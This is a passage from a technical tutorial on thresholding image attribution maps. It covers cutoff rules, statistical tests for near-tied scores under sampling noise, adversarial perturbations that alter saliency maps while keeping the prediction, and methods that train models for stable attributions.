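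No range of percentages suited every case. The score peaked sharply in some cases and broadly in others, and in one case the percentage hardly mattered. In the example for which the paper gives figures, most of the individual methods scored highest when cut to the top 10% to 30%. The best percentage also changed with the maps included. For one image, it fell from 19% to 15% after the researchers added a map of random noise, and the ROAD score rose slightly from 0.295 to 0.314.

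The experiment supports the claim that no single percentage works everywhere. It gives weaker support for choosing the percentage by ROAD, because it used the same score to select the cutoff and evaluate the result, with no separate test. Setting scores below the cutoff to zero also creates ties. If a map keeps only its top 10% of pixels, the other 90% are tied at zero, so a test that hides the "top 20%" must take half of its pixels from that tied group.

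The choice of percentage can even change which parts of an image the model appears to rely on. Kim, Koo and colleagues varied the percentile cutoff that RectGrad applies in each layer, using three photographs of cabbage butterflies. At the 0th percentile, the maps were incomprehensible. They improved up to the 20th and then hardly changed until the 80th. Between the 80th and 90th, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass. Above the 95th, they showed mainly the spots on its wings.

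A reader would conclude from one map that the model uses the surroundings, and from the other that it uses the wing pattern. The researchers judged these maps by eye. Their cutoffs affect how scores pass through the network, so the percentages do not carry over to a finished map. When they compared RectGrad with other methods, they cut the other maps at the 95th percentile so that all the maps showed a similar number of pixels. Without that step, RectGrad might have looked cleaner only because it showed fewer pixels.

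### A share of the total score

Another rule keeps the smallest number of regions that together hold a chosen share $\rho$ of the total:

$$k = \min \Big\{ m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_{(i)} \ge \rho \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{(i)} \Big\}$$

Keeping the highest-scoring pixels until they reach a set share of the total attribution shows which regions account for most of it. This rule is most meaningful for methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to a change in the model's output. It keeps more pixels when the attribution is spread out and fewer when it is concentrated.

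The scores for A to H total 3.70, and 80% of that is 2.96. A to E total 2.92, so the rule also includes F. It avoids splitting the near-tied group here only because A to E fall 0.04 short.

The rule also splits pixels whose scores are exactly tied. In the two-object example from Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, the first object holds 75% of the attribution and the second 24%. To reach 80%, the rule selects all of the first object and about a fifth of the second, even though every pixel in the second has the same score.

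Low and negative scores can also shift the cut. If H scored −0.80 instead of 0.10, the total would fall to 2.80 and the 80% target to 2.24, which A to D already reach. The rule would then drop E and F because of H, a region it would never select. Summing only the positive scores avoids this, but the caption should then state this choice. In full-resolution maps, thousands of weak pixels can make up much of the total, as they did in the fireboat photograph.

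### Gaps and histograms

The remaining rules adapt to the scores themselves. The simplest finds the largest gap between neighbouring scores and cuts there:

$$k = \arg\max_m \, \big( s_{(m)} - s_{(m+1)} \big)$$

The largest-gap rule places the cutoff at the widest gap between consecutive ranked scores. For A to H, that gap is 0.38, between A and B, so the rule selects only A. The second-largest gap is 0.28, between F and G. If A scored 0.79, the gap between F and G would be the largest, and the rule would select six regions instead of one. The rule works best with a small number of regions. In a map of 50,176 pixels, the largest gap usually separates a few outliers at the top from the rest, so the rule may select only a handful of pixels.

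Otsu's method considers the average of each group as well as the gap between them. For every possible cut, it calculates

$$\sigma_B^2 = w_0 w_1 (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of regions below and above the cut and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average scores. It chooses the cut with the highest value. For A to H, the top-6 cut scores 0.0326 and the top-1 cut comes second with 0.0273, so Otsu selects A to F.

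Otsu's method works well when the scores form two distinct groups, but A to H look more like three, with one high score, five in the middle and two low ones. The method has to merge two of these groups, and a small change can alter which two. If A scored 0.96 instead of 0.90, the method would select A alone. Squaring all the scores first would have the same effect, even though it leaves their order unchanged.

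Kapur's method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. It sorts the scores into bins and chooses the cut that maximises the combined entropy of the two sides:

$$-\sum_{i<t} \frac{p_i}{P} \ln \frac{p_i}{P} \; - \; \sum_{i \ge t} \frac{p_i}{1-P} \ln \frac{p_i}{1-P}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$, $t$ is the first bin above the cut, and $P$ is the share of pixels below the cut.

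*ELF* (Benbihi, Geist and Pradalier, 2019) applied Kapur's method to gradient maps to find keypoints, distinctive spots that software can recognise in another photograph of the same scene. They chose this method because it preserves as much information as possible about the scores above the cutoff, where they then searched for local peaks. Blurring each map before calculating the cutoff improved their results. Their maps show what activates a layer of the network rather than what supports a class, so their success is only indirect evidence for using the rule on attribution maps.

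When there are few scores, the result of Kapur's method depends heavily on the bins. With bins 0.01 wide, each of A to H has its own bin, so the combined entropy is highest when the two sides are equal in size. The method therefore selects A to D, which splits the near-tied group. With bins 0.1 wide, starting at zero, it selects A to F.

### The longest stable range of cutoffs

One can also lower the cutoff gradually, without examining the scores, and find the longest range over which the mask (the selected area of the image) barely changes. If "barely changes" means that no region enters or leaves, this is the same as the largest-gap rule. For regions A to H, the mask contains only A for all cutoffs above 0.52 and up to 0.90.

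Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery*, use a version that takes account of the layout. They lower the cutoff in about 64 equal steps and count the separate connected areas $c(t)$ at each one. A stable range is a run of steps in which

$$|c(t_{j+1}) - c(t_j)| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \in \{0, 1\}$$

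They pick the longest such run and use the lowest cutoff in it, which gives the largest mask that still counts as stable.

They compared this rule with two others on electron microscope images of computer chips, by measuring how well a classifier could then identify the type of defect. The F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.60 with a fixed cutoff of 0.5, 0.65 with Otsu's method and 0.75 with their own rule. The images came from one manufacturing stage, and the maps show how poorly a model reconstructed each part of the image, not attribution. Chip defects also tend to be compact areas that stand out from a regular background, which favours a rule based on connected areas.

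The number of connected areas can stay the same while the mask changes a lot. Suppose A to H lie side by side in that order. Lowering the cutoff from 0.90 to 0 expands the mask from one region to eight, but it remains one connected area. The rule would treat the whole range as stable and, if the sweep goes down to zero, select the entire image. If none of the eight regions touched, the rule would select only A for the same scores with $\varepsilon$ = 0.

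### The limits of adaptive rules

Adaptive rules have an advantage over fixed ones. The largest-gap rule and Otsu's method select the same regions when all the scores are shifted or stretched, so they select the same regions in two images whose scores have the same pattern but different ranges. Stretching doesn't affect a cutoff set at a fraction of the maximum, but shifting can change which regions it selects. If every region scored 0.5 more, a 20% cutoff would keep all eight.

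The same property prevents these rules from detecting near-ties. Suppose an image contains only the near-tied group, B to F, with scores from 0.52 to 0.48. A sensible rule would report no clear cutoff. Otsu's method still returns one, even though its two best options, selecting B and C or selecting B, C and D, score exactly the same. The largest-gap rule has four equal gaps to choose from.

Checking how well the chosen cut separates the groups does not reliably catch such cases. A natural measure of separation is $\sigma_B^2$ divided by the total variance of the scores, which is 1 for a perfect separation. This ratio is 0.65 for Otsu's cut of A to H, where the margin is 0.28, and 0.75 for its cut of B to F, where the margin is 0.01. It is higher for the worse cut because it compares the scores only with one another.

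In a dense map, the cutoff can fall among nearly tied pixels even when the scores form no obvious cluster. If the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, Otsu's method would cut at 0.5, where consecutive scores differ by about 0.00002. If all the scores are identical, no histogram rule can separate the pixels.

Deciding whether a gap of 0.01 between scores is real requires information that a single map does not contain, such as how much the scores vary between runs. A rule can place the cutoff at the widest gap, but that gap may still be too small to reflect a real difference.

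### Matching the rule to the purpose

Top-k selection is the right rule when two selected sets must be the same size, as in top-k intersection or a test that hides an equal number of pixels in each image. Researchers should choose $k$ before seeing the results. Repeating the comparison at several values of $k$ shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

Keeping the highest-scoring regions until they reach a set share of the total score is easier to interpret when the goal is to show a person what accounts for most of a prediction, provided that the scores add up to something meaningful. A fixed cutoff value suits scores with real units. It is also the only one of these rules that can select nothing when no part of an image was important, since the others always select at least one region when the scores are positive.

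For drawing boxes around objects, a cutoff set at a fraction of the maximum score is reasonable, but the fraction should be chosen on a few labelled images outside the test set. Anyone who has such labels should also consider training on them. When Choe and colleagues trained a simple model on the labelled images they had set aside for tuning, it averaged 75.7%, while the best of the six attribution methods averaged 64.0%.

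Comparisons of attribution methods shouldn't rest on a single cutoff, because results over the whole range of cutoffs are more informative. When the objects' outlines are known, adding up the scores inside each outline requires no cutoff.

Otsu's method is useful for processing many images whose scores form two clear groups. The largest-gap rule works similarly for maps with few regions. Kapur's method suits searches for local peaks, and the longest stable range suits compact targets on a plain background. Before using any of these rules, it helps to check the histograms of a few maps for the expected groups.

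Many purposes don't require an exact number of regions, so you can choose a number that gives a wider margin. For example, showing the top six of regions A to H instead of the top five widens the margin from 0.01 to 0.28.

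## Testing whether sampling noise decides the selection

SmoothGrad, RISE, LIME and sampled Shapley values all rely on random samples, so their scores are estimates. If C scores 0.51 and D scores 0.50, C may rank higher only because the run used too few samples. Repeating the explanation with new random samples shows how much the scores vary and whether the gap between C and D is large enough to trust.

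As the number of samples grows, each region's score converges to a limit. A test for sampling noise concerns the order of these limits for one model, one image and one choice of settings. It does not show how a retrained model would rank the regions. It also differs from methods that add noise to the input to obtain guarantees, although SmoothGrad draws its samples in much the same way.

### Random seeds and settings in the SAM study

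In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much attribution maps change with a method's random seed and settings. They used 1,735 photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a "robust" version of each, trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image. They compared maps by structural similarity, which is 1 when two maps are identical.

| What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
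|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad: number of noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion: patch width, by 1 pixel | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion: patch width, from 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The LIME figures show sampling noise most clearly because only the seed changed. For SmoothGrad, the researchers compared maps made from the default 50 noisy copies with maps made from 100 to 800. The robust models' maps hardly changed, presumably because their gradients vary less between noisy copies, so 50 copies were already enough.

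Occlusion uses no random numbers, so more samples cannot fix its sensitivity to patch width. In one test image, a tennis ball 84 pixels wide sat on a blank background. Patches 5, 17 and 29 pixels wide all produced an empty map, because they hid too little of the ball to change the model's output.

Averaging over many images can hide how much the seed affects the map of a single image. Bansal and colleagues scored LIME maps by adding the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image and recording the model's output. When they averaged this score over all the images, changing the number of superpixels caused 130.5 times as much variation as changing the seed. Random errors in individual images probably cancelled out in the average, while a different number of superpixels shifted many images in the same direction.

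The classifiers in the study are now old. The figures also don't show how many pixels would enter or leave a selected set, because structural similarity compares whole maps. Finding that number requires looking at the scores on either side of the cutoff.

### Comparing two scores across the cutoff

Suppose a top-3 cut of regions A to H selects C and leaves out D. To test the gap between them:

1. Run the method on $n$ samples and keep each sample's scores, not only their average.
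2. For each sample, subtract D's score from C's to get a difference $d_i$.
3. Calculate the mean difference $\bar{d}$ and the standard deviation $s_d$ of the differences.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

If the two limits were equal, $z$ would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of repetitions, which is the usual significance level.

Subtracting the two scores within each sample matters because the same noisy copy or mask often raises or lowers both together. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard deviation of 0.10. Treating them as independent would give 0.14 and double the number of samples that seem necessary. If the scores tend to move in opposite directions, treating them as independent underestimates the standard deviation of their difference, which makes the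 test too likely to find a difference.

Some methods don't produce a score for each sample. LIME gets its scores from a fit to all the samples at once, and SmoothGrad has the same problem when it takes absolute values after averaging. For these, one can repeat the whole explanation with different seeds and treat each run as one observation. With only 20 runs, the threshold for $z$ rises from 1.96 to about 2.09 because the standard deviation is uncertain.

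### How many samples a gap needs

Let $\Delta$ be the true gap and $\sigma_d$ the standard deviation of the difference in a single sample. The expected value of $z$ is $\Delta\sqrt{n}/\sigma_d$. For C and D, the gap is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the expected $z$ reaches 1.96 at about 385 samples.

That number is less reassuring than it sounds. If the expected $z$ is exactly at the threshold, about half of all repetitions will fall below it. To detect the gap in 80% of repetitions (80% power), the expected $z$ has to be 0.84 higher:

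$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\Delta^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.10^2}{0.01^2} = 784$$

The gap appears squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the number of samples. With the same standard deviation throughout:

| Gap | Samples for an expected $z$ of 1.96 | Samples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (F and G) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 (B and F) | 25 | 49 |
| 0.01 (C and D) | 385 | 784 |
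| 0.001 | 38,416 | 78,400 |
| 0.00002 | 96 million | 196 million |
| 0 (exact tie) | never | never |

The formula gives one sample as enough to separate F from G, but the standard deviation can't be estimated from one sample. Twenty samples would estimate it to within about 16%, which is more than enough for such a wide gap. SmoothGrad's default of 50 copies is only just enough to separate B from F, and far too few to separate any two neighbours in between.

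In a 224 by 224 map whose scores run from 0 to 1, neighbouring ranks differ by 0.00002 on average. It is therefore practically impossible to separate the pixels on either side of a typical top-k cutoff unless the scores vary far less from sample to sample than they do here.

If two limits are exactly equal, the expected $z$ is zero however many samples one draws. More samples can only show that any gap is small. After 10,000 samples, the 95% confidence interval for C minus D would extend about 0.002 either side of the observed difference. If the interval runs from −0.001 to 0.003, C and D are equal for most practical purposes, though they may not be exactly tied.

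### Testing a pair because it ranked high

The 5% error rate holds only for a pair that someone chose before seeing the scores. Suppose B to F have identical limits. A single run will still rank them, and someone might then test the highest against the lowest. If the estimates are independent and equally variable, an ordinary 5% test of that pair will give a false positive in about 29% of runs.

When two regions are tied, a one-sided 5% test of whether the higher-scoring one is really higher gives a false positive in 10% of runs, because the data decided which region came first and it could have been either. Halving the level corrects this. With several regions, an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is enough to check whether the winner is really the best. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) traces this result for normally distributed scores to Gutmann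 and Maymin in 1987, and *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) extends it to many other distributions.

The simplest correction is to choose the pair from one batch of samples and test it on a fresh batch. Selective inference needs no second batch, because it calculates how surprising the gap is among only the outcomes that would have led to the same test.

### Verifying a whole top-k set

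A top-3 set of A to H is correct only if each of its three regions really outscores each of the five others, which makes 15 comparisons. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, give a p-value for each one. For a selected region $i$ and an unselected region $j$, with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ and standard errors $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1 - \Phi(z_{ij})}{1 - \Phi(t_{ij})}, \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}$$

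The numerator is the ordinary one-sided p-value. The denominator corrects for selection. It is the probability, given the other scores, that $i$ would have scored higher than every unselected region if $i$ and $j$ had equal true scores. The value $t_{ij}$ is the lowest score at which that would happen. The set passes at the 5% level if all 15 p-values are at most 0.05. The procedure needs no further correction for the number of comparisons, because the set fails if even one p-value is above 0.05.

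If every score has a standard error of 0.02, the comparison of C with D has the largest p-value. The denominator is 1/2, which doubles the one-sided p-value to about 0.72. The data therefore give no reason to prefer this top-3 set to one with D in place of C.

When the standard errors differ, testing only the two regions at the cutoff can be badly misleading. Suppose C and D have standard errors of 0.001, but E's is 0.05. C's lead over D is then clearly significant, with a $z$ of about 7. But C leads E by only 0.02, with a p-value of about 0.69, so E might easily belong in the top 3.

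Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a case in which the variable with the highest true score was very noisy, and its observed score happened to fall below the leaders' scores. A test comparing only the winner with the runner-up gave a p-value of 0.000000002 for the wrong winner. At a 5% level, that test would err at least 34.4% of the time in this setting. Their own test, which also included the noisy variable, gave a p-value of 0.42.

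### Results on feature rankings

In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) applied these tests to Shapley values on five datasets with 12 to 30 features. They explained 30 inputs from each dataset 50 times each, using two sampling methods. For each input, they treated the most common ranking as correct and counted how often a wrong ranking or a wrong top-5 set passed the tests. Even for the worst input in each setting, the error rate never exceeded the chosen level of 5%, 10% or 20%.

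The tests confirmed few rankings, however. On a German credit dataset, at the 5% level, they couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. At the 20% level, the median number of confirmed ranks was two.

The guarantee assumes that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known standard errors. Independence is the most doubtful assumption for images, because SmoothGrad, RISE and LIME use the same samples to score every region. KernelSHAP, one of the methods in the experiment, also shares samples between features, and its error rates still stayed within the limits. That is encouraging, but neighbouring pixels may be much more strongly correlated than columns in a table. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) addresses correlated scores.

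The test is also hard to pass on a map with many pixels. Selecting the top 10% of a 224 by 224 map involves about 227 million comparisons between selected and unselected pixels, and all of them must succeed. Near-ties at the cutoff make that almost impossible, so the test is better suited to a map of a few dozen regions.

### Why sampling until the result is significant fails

Drawing samples until C and D differ significantly inflates the error rate, because each check is another opportunity for a false positive. If C and D are exactly tied and someone checks after every sample, $z$ will eventually cross 1.96, and the test will falsely indicate a difference.

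Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways round this. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test, which demands stronger evidence so that the error rate holds whenever sampling stops. StableSHAP discards the samples for an unresolved pair and draws a new, larger batch, whose size depends on the observed gap:

$$n = \left( \frac{1.96}{s_i - s_j} \right)^2 \left( \tilde{\sigma}_i^2 + \tilde{\sigma}_j^2 \right)$$

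Here $\tilde{\sigma}_i$ and $\tilde{\sigma}_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples. This calculation adapts the 385-sample one to scores with separate samples, so it has the same weakness. The paper suggests a buffer of, for example, 10%, but if the observed gap is accurate, that raises the chance of success in the next round only from 50% to about 54%. A larger buffer would avoid some of the repeats.

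StableSHAP takes most of its samples for features near the cutoff. In one example from census data, the top feature, marital status, led by so much that it never needed more than the initial 100 samples. This approach works for methods that can sample each feature separately, but not for methods such as KernelSHAP, where discarding the samples for one pair of features means discarding them all.

SPRT-SHAP confirmed which features belonged in the top 5 for all ten combinations of dataset and error level, but confirmed their order for only one. This is encouraging for choosing which pixels to show, because that choice doesn't depend on the order of the selected pixels.

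### Finding the top k within a tolerance

Near-ties become much cheaper to handle if small mistakes are acceptable. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, look for $k$ features whose true Shapley values $\phi_i$ all satisfy

$$\phi_i \ge \phi_{(k)} - \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$th highest true value. For a top-3 cut of A to H with $\varepsilon$ = 0.02, the lowest acceptable score is 0.49. A with any two of B, C, D and E would count as correct, but a set that included F would not. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.03 would make F acceptable too.

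The method calculates a confidence interval for each feature. It then finds the selected feature with the lowest lower limit and the unselected feature with the highest upper limit. If that upper limit exceeds that lower limit by no more than $\varepsilon$, the method stops sampling. Otherwise, it draws more samples for those two features and checks again.

For C and D, sampling would stop once the half-widths of the two intervals added up to at most 0.03, which is the gap of 0.01 plus the tolerance of 0.02. Without the tolerance, the limit would be 0.01, which takes nine times as many samples to reach. The tolerance also lets sampling stop when two scores are exactly tied.

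Kariyappa and colleagues tested their methods on four credit datasets with 11 to 61 features. They looked for the top 4 features with a tolerance of 0.005 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Their methods needed 1.2 to 14.2 times fewer model evaluations than narrowing every interval to the tolerance. The largest reduction was on the dataset with 61 features, from about 398,000 evaluations to 28,000, which is still a lot for a single explanation.

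The intervals are also less reliable than the one-in-a-million figure suggests. They rely on a normal approximation far out in the tails. The formula also doesn't correct for checking the intervals repeatedly as samples accumulate, so the warning about sampling until a result appears seems to apply here too. The experiments measured how much computation it took to find the features, but not how often the selection was wrong.

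For an image, choosing $\varepsilon$ means deciding how large a difference in score matters. This is easiest when the scores have real units. For example, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ could mean a tolerance of two percentage points in the model's probability for "dog".

### P-values for a salient region

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, also use selective inference, but for noise in the image rather than in the explanation. They treat a brain scan as an unknown true signal plus random pixel noise. They threshold a CAM map at a fixed value to select a region, then test whether its average brightness differs from that of the same region in a healthy person's scan.

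An ordinary test is biased because the network may have picked the region because noise made it stand out. The corrected test therefore considers only noise that would have led to the same region. To make this feasible, the researchers hold everything fixed except the difference in average brightness, which leaves a single number $z$ to vary. Many networks consist of piecewise linear operations, so software can compute exactly which values of $z$ leave the region unchanged. The p-value comes from a normal distribution restricted to those values.

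For one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. In simulations with pure noise, the corrected test kept false positives at the intended 5%, while the ordinary test didn't. The corrected test also detected real differences more often than a Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for every region the network could have selected.

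The method assumes that pixel noise is normally distributed, independent between pixels and of known size, and that the reference scan is suitable. Near-ties don't invalidate the p-value, but they can weaken the test. If many pixels are close to the cutoff, a slight change in $z$ alters the region, which may leave few values for comparison. A small p-value is evidence that the two scans differ in that region, but not that C matters more to the model than D or that the model relied on the region at all. *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package for this kind of inference in deep learning models.

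### Selection frequency and a three-way display

Selection frequency is easier to calculate and to show. If $m$ of $R$ runs with different seeds select a region under the same cutoff rule, its frequency is $f = m/R$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{R}}$$

With 20 runs, a frequency of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.7.

Suppose the scores of A to H vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over a very large number of runs, a top-3 cut would select them this often:

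| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 59% | 36% | 19% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

A map can show these frequencies by dividing the regions into three groups. One reasonable choice is to mark a region as selected if its frequency is at least 95%, not selected if it is at most 5%, and undecided in between. Here A is selected, G and H are not, and B to F are undecided. A top-6 cut would leave no region undecided. Solid colour, hatching and no colour would make the groups easy to tell apart.

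Twenty runs are too few to apply these limits reliably. F would appear in at most one of the 20 runs nearly half the time, and the display would then mark it as not selected. The standard error formula gives zero for a region selected in all 20 runs, but the region's true frequency could still be as low as about 86%. To conclude with 95% confidence that the frequency is above 95%, a region must be selected in all of 59 runs. With only 20 runs, it is better to use wider limits or to describe the groups by what happened, such as "selected in all 20 runs".

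If the standard errors are known, significance tests can produce a similar display. To choose the top three of eight regions, select a region if it significantly outscores at least five others, and don't select it if at least three others significantly outscore it. The rest are undecided. Because this involves many comparisons, each test needs a stricter significance level than 5%.

Selection frequencies also depend on the number of samples in each run. With the original difference of 0.01 and standard deviation of 0.10, C outranks D in 84% of runs with 100 samples and in 97.5% of runs with 385. If the two are exactly tied, C outranks D in 50% of runs regardless of the number of samples. A caption should therefore give both the number of runs and the number of samples per run.

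## Testing the selection against small input changes

More samples reduce sampling noise, but the selected set can still change when the photograph changes slightly. Two shots of the same scene differ in almost every pixel value, and saving a shot as a JPEG changes those values again. Someone may also edit an image to mislead the map's readers.

### Why near-tied pixels swap first

Suppose the scores are plain gradients, and let $I_i(x)$ be the score of pixel $i$ in image $x$. Pixel $i$ leads pixel $j$ by the gap $h(x) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$. Adding a small change $\delta$ to the image turns the gap into roughly

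$$h(x + \delta) \approx h(x) + (H_i - H_j) \cdot \delta$$

Here $H_i$ is the gradient of pixel $i$'s score, which lists how strongly that score responds to each value in the image. The scores are first derivatives of the model's output, so $H_i$ consists of second derivatives and describes the model's curvature. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the gap changes by at most $\|\delta\| \, \|H_i - H_j\|$. To first order, the two pixels can swap only if

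$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{h(x)}{\|H_i - H_j\|}$$

If A to H are gradient scores and $\|H_i - H_j\|$ is 1 for every pair, an input change of size 0.01 can close the gap of 0.01 between C and D, while closing the gap of 0.28 between F and G takes a change of size 0.28. In a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changing seven of the 150,528 values by one brightness level (1/255) gives a change of size 0.01, approximately, and changing about 5,100 of them gives one of size 0.28. Nobody would see either change. The value of 1 for $\|H_i - H_j\|$ is only an illustration, and real networks may be flatter or more curved.

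A pair of regions with a wider score gap can sometimes swap under a smaller input change. If the norm were 0.1 for C and D but 1 for C and F, C and D would need an input change of size 0.1 to swap, whereas C and F could swap at 0.03. The top-3 set changes as soon as any of its 15 pairs of selected and unselected regions swaps.

Random noise changes the gap much less than the worst-case direction described by the bound. If noise raises or lowers every value by $\epsilon$ at random, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of $\epsilon \|H_i - H_j\|$, which is 0.031 when $\epsilon$ is 8 brightness levels and the norm is 1. D would then overtake C about 37% of the time, and G would practically never overtake F. A deliberate change of 8 levels per value could move a gap by up to 388 times that standard deviation, where 388 is the square root of the number of values. Random noise can still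 scramble the ranking in a full-resolution map, because 0.031 is more than 1,500 times the average gap of 0.00002 between neighbouring ranks.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) analyse a simple model that passes one weighted sum of the pixels through a curved function, $S = g(w \cdot x)$. They show that a small change to every pixel can alter the scores by a proportion that grows with the number of pixels. But each score in this model is $w_i \, g'(w \cdot x)$, so the change multiplies every score by the same factor, and curvature alone doesn't reorder the pixels as long as $g'$ stays positive. Pixels can swap ranks only if their scores change by different proportions, as they usually do in deeper networks.

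The formula also fails for many common networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs. Their gradient is constant within small regions of input space and jumps at the borders, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The formula would therefore wrongly indicate that no swap can occur.

### An attack that leaves the prediction alone

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the change that would alter a map most without altering the predicted class:

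$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x), I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and the same prediction}$$

The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no single value changes by more than $\epsilon$. In their top-k attack, $D$ is the negative of the share of the total score held by the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest. The attack works like this:

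1. Calculate how that share responds to each value in the image.
2. Move every value by 0.5 brightness levels in the direction that lowers the share.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original.
4. Repeat 300 times, then keep the image with the lowest share among those that the model still puts in the original class.

For networks whose second derivatives vanish, they calculated the direction on a smoothed copy of the network. The resulting images also fooled the original.

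They tested 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using a small network called SqueezeNet. They made the maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a refinement of LRP that compares the image with a reference. Random noise of 8 brightness levels reduced the average overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after to below 30% for all three methods. The top-k attack reduced it much further. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack.

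Two other versions of the attack moved the attribution to different parts of the image. One shifted the map's centre of mass as far as possible. It lowered the top-1000 overlap about as much as the top-k attack did but produced a more visible change. The other moved attribution into a chosen area. In a photograph that the network correctly classified as a trailer truck, it moved the attribution to a cloud above the truck. Random noise scrambled individual pixels but left the overall shape of the maps much the same.

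Maps for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, were harder to change. This fits the argument that fragility grows with the number of pixels, but the researchers also used a different network for these images.

The top-k attack tries to reduce the original top-k pixels' share of the total score, not to swap nearly tied pixels. In the running example, A to C hold 52.2% of the total. Lowering A from 0.90 to 0.70 would reduce this to 49.4% without changing the top-3 set. Raising D from 0.50 to 0.515 would change the set but only reduce the share to 52.0%. The first change meets the attack's objective better, so the attack's failure on an image doesn't show that the selection is stable at the cutoff.

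### Distance between maps and overlap at the top

Many defences against small adversarial input changes try to keep the whole map close to the original in Euclidean distance, but this can fail to preserve the top pixels. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two perturbed maps. The one closer to the original shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels with it, while the more distant one shared 92%.

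In the running example, raising A's score by 0.10 changes the map by 0.10 but leaves the top 3 the same. Swapping the scores of C and D changes the map by only 0.014 but replaces one of the top 3 pixels.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports better results than every baseline on six architectures, with non-overlapping interquartile ranges. It uses three stability measures, including the local Lipschitz constant, which compares the change in the scores with the change in the image. A method can do well on such a measure and still swap near-tied pixels in and out of the top k, so these results don't show whether the method's top-k sets are stable.

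### Explanation thickness

Chen and colleagues propose a measure of ranking stability that they call thickness. For a pair of pixels $i$ and $j$, it starts with a perturbed image $x'$ and the straight line $x(t) = (1-t)x + tx'$ that joins it to the original. The thickness is the share of that line on which $i$ scores at least as high as $j$, averaged over many perturbed images:

$$\tilde{\Theta}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \left[ \int_0^1 \mathbb{1}\big[h(x(t)) \ge 0\big] \, dt \right]$$

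The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This makes the measure change in jumps, which is unsuitable for training a network, so they replace it with the average gap along the line, $\Theta_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \big[ \int_0^1 h(x(t)) \, dt \big]$. For changes of size up to $\epsilon$, they bound it by

$$h(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{2} \|H_i - H_j\| \; \le \; \Theta_{ij} \; \le \; h(x) + \epsilon (L_i + L_j)$$

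where $L_i$ is the largest norm of $H_i$ within that distance. A wide gap and low curvature both raise the lower bound. The factor of 1/2 appears because a point on the line is on average only halfway to $x'$. Their proof of the lower bound uses a first-order approximation, so it is not a strict guarantee.

The average gap can stay positive even when two pixels swap order along the line. With $\epsilon$ = 0.015 and a norm of 1, the lower bound on the average gap between C and D is 0.0025, but D could still lead C by 0.005 at the far end of the line.

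For a whole selection, Chen and colleagues average $\Theta_{ij}$ over all pairs of selected and unselected pixels. This average again gives little weight to near-ties. For the top 3 of A to H, the average gap is 0.29, although the margin between C and D is only 0.01. Raising A from 0.90 to 1.20 would increase the average to 0.39 without changing that margin.

### Training a model to have stable attributions

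R2ET, the training method that Chen and colleagues derive from this bound, adds two terms to the usual classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$:

$$\min_w \; \mathcal{L}_{cls} - \lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x, i, j) \Big] + \lambda_2 \, \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \|H(x)\| \big]$$

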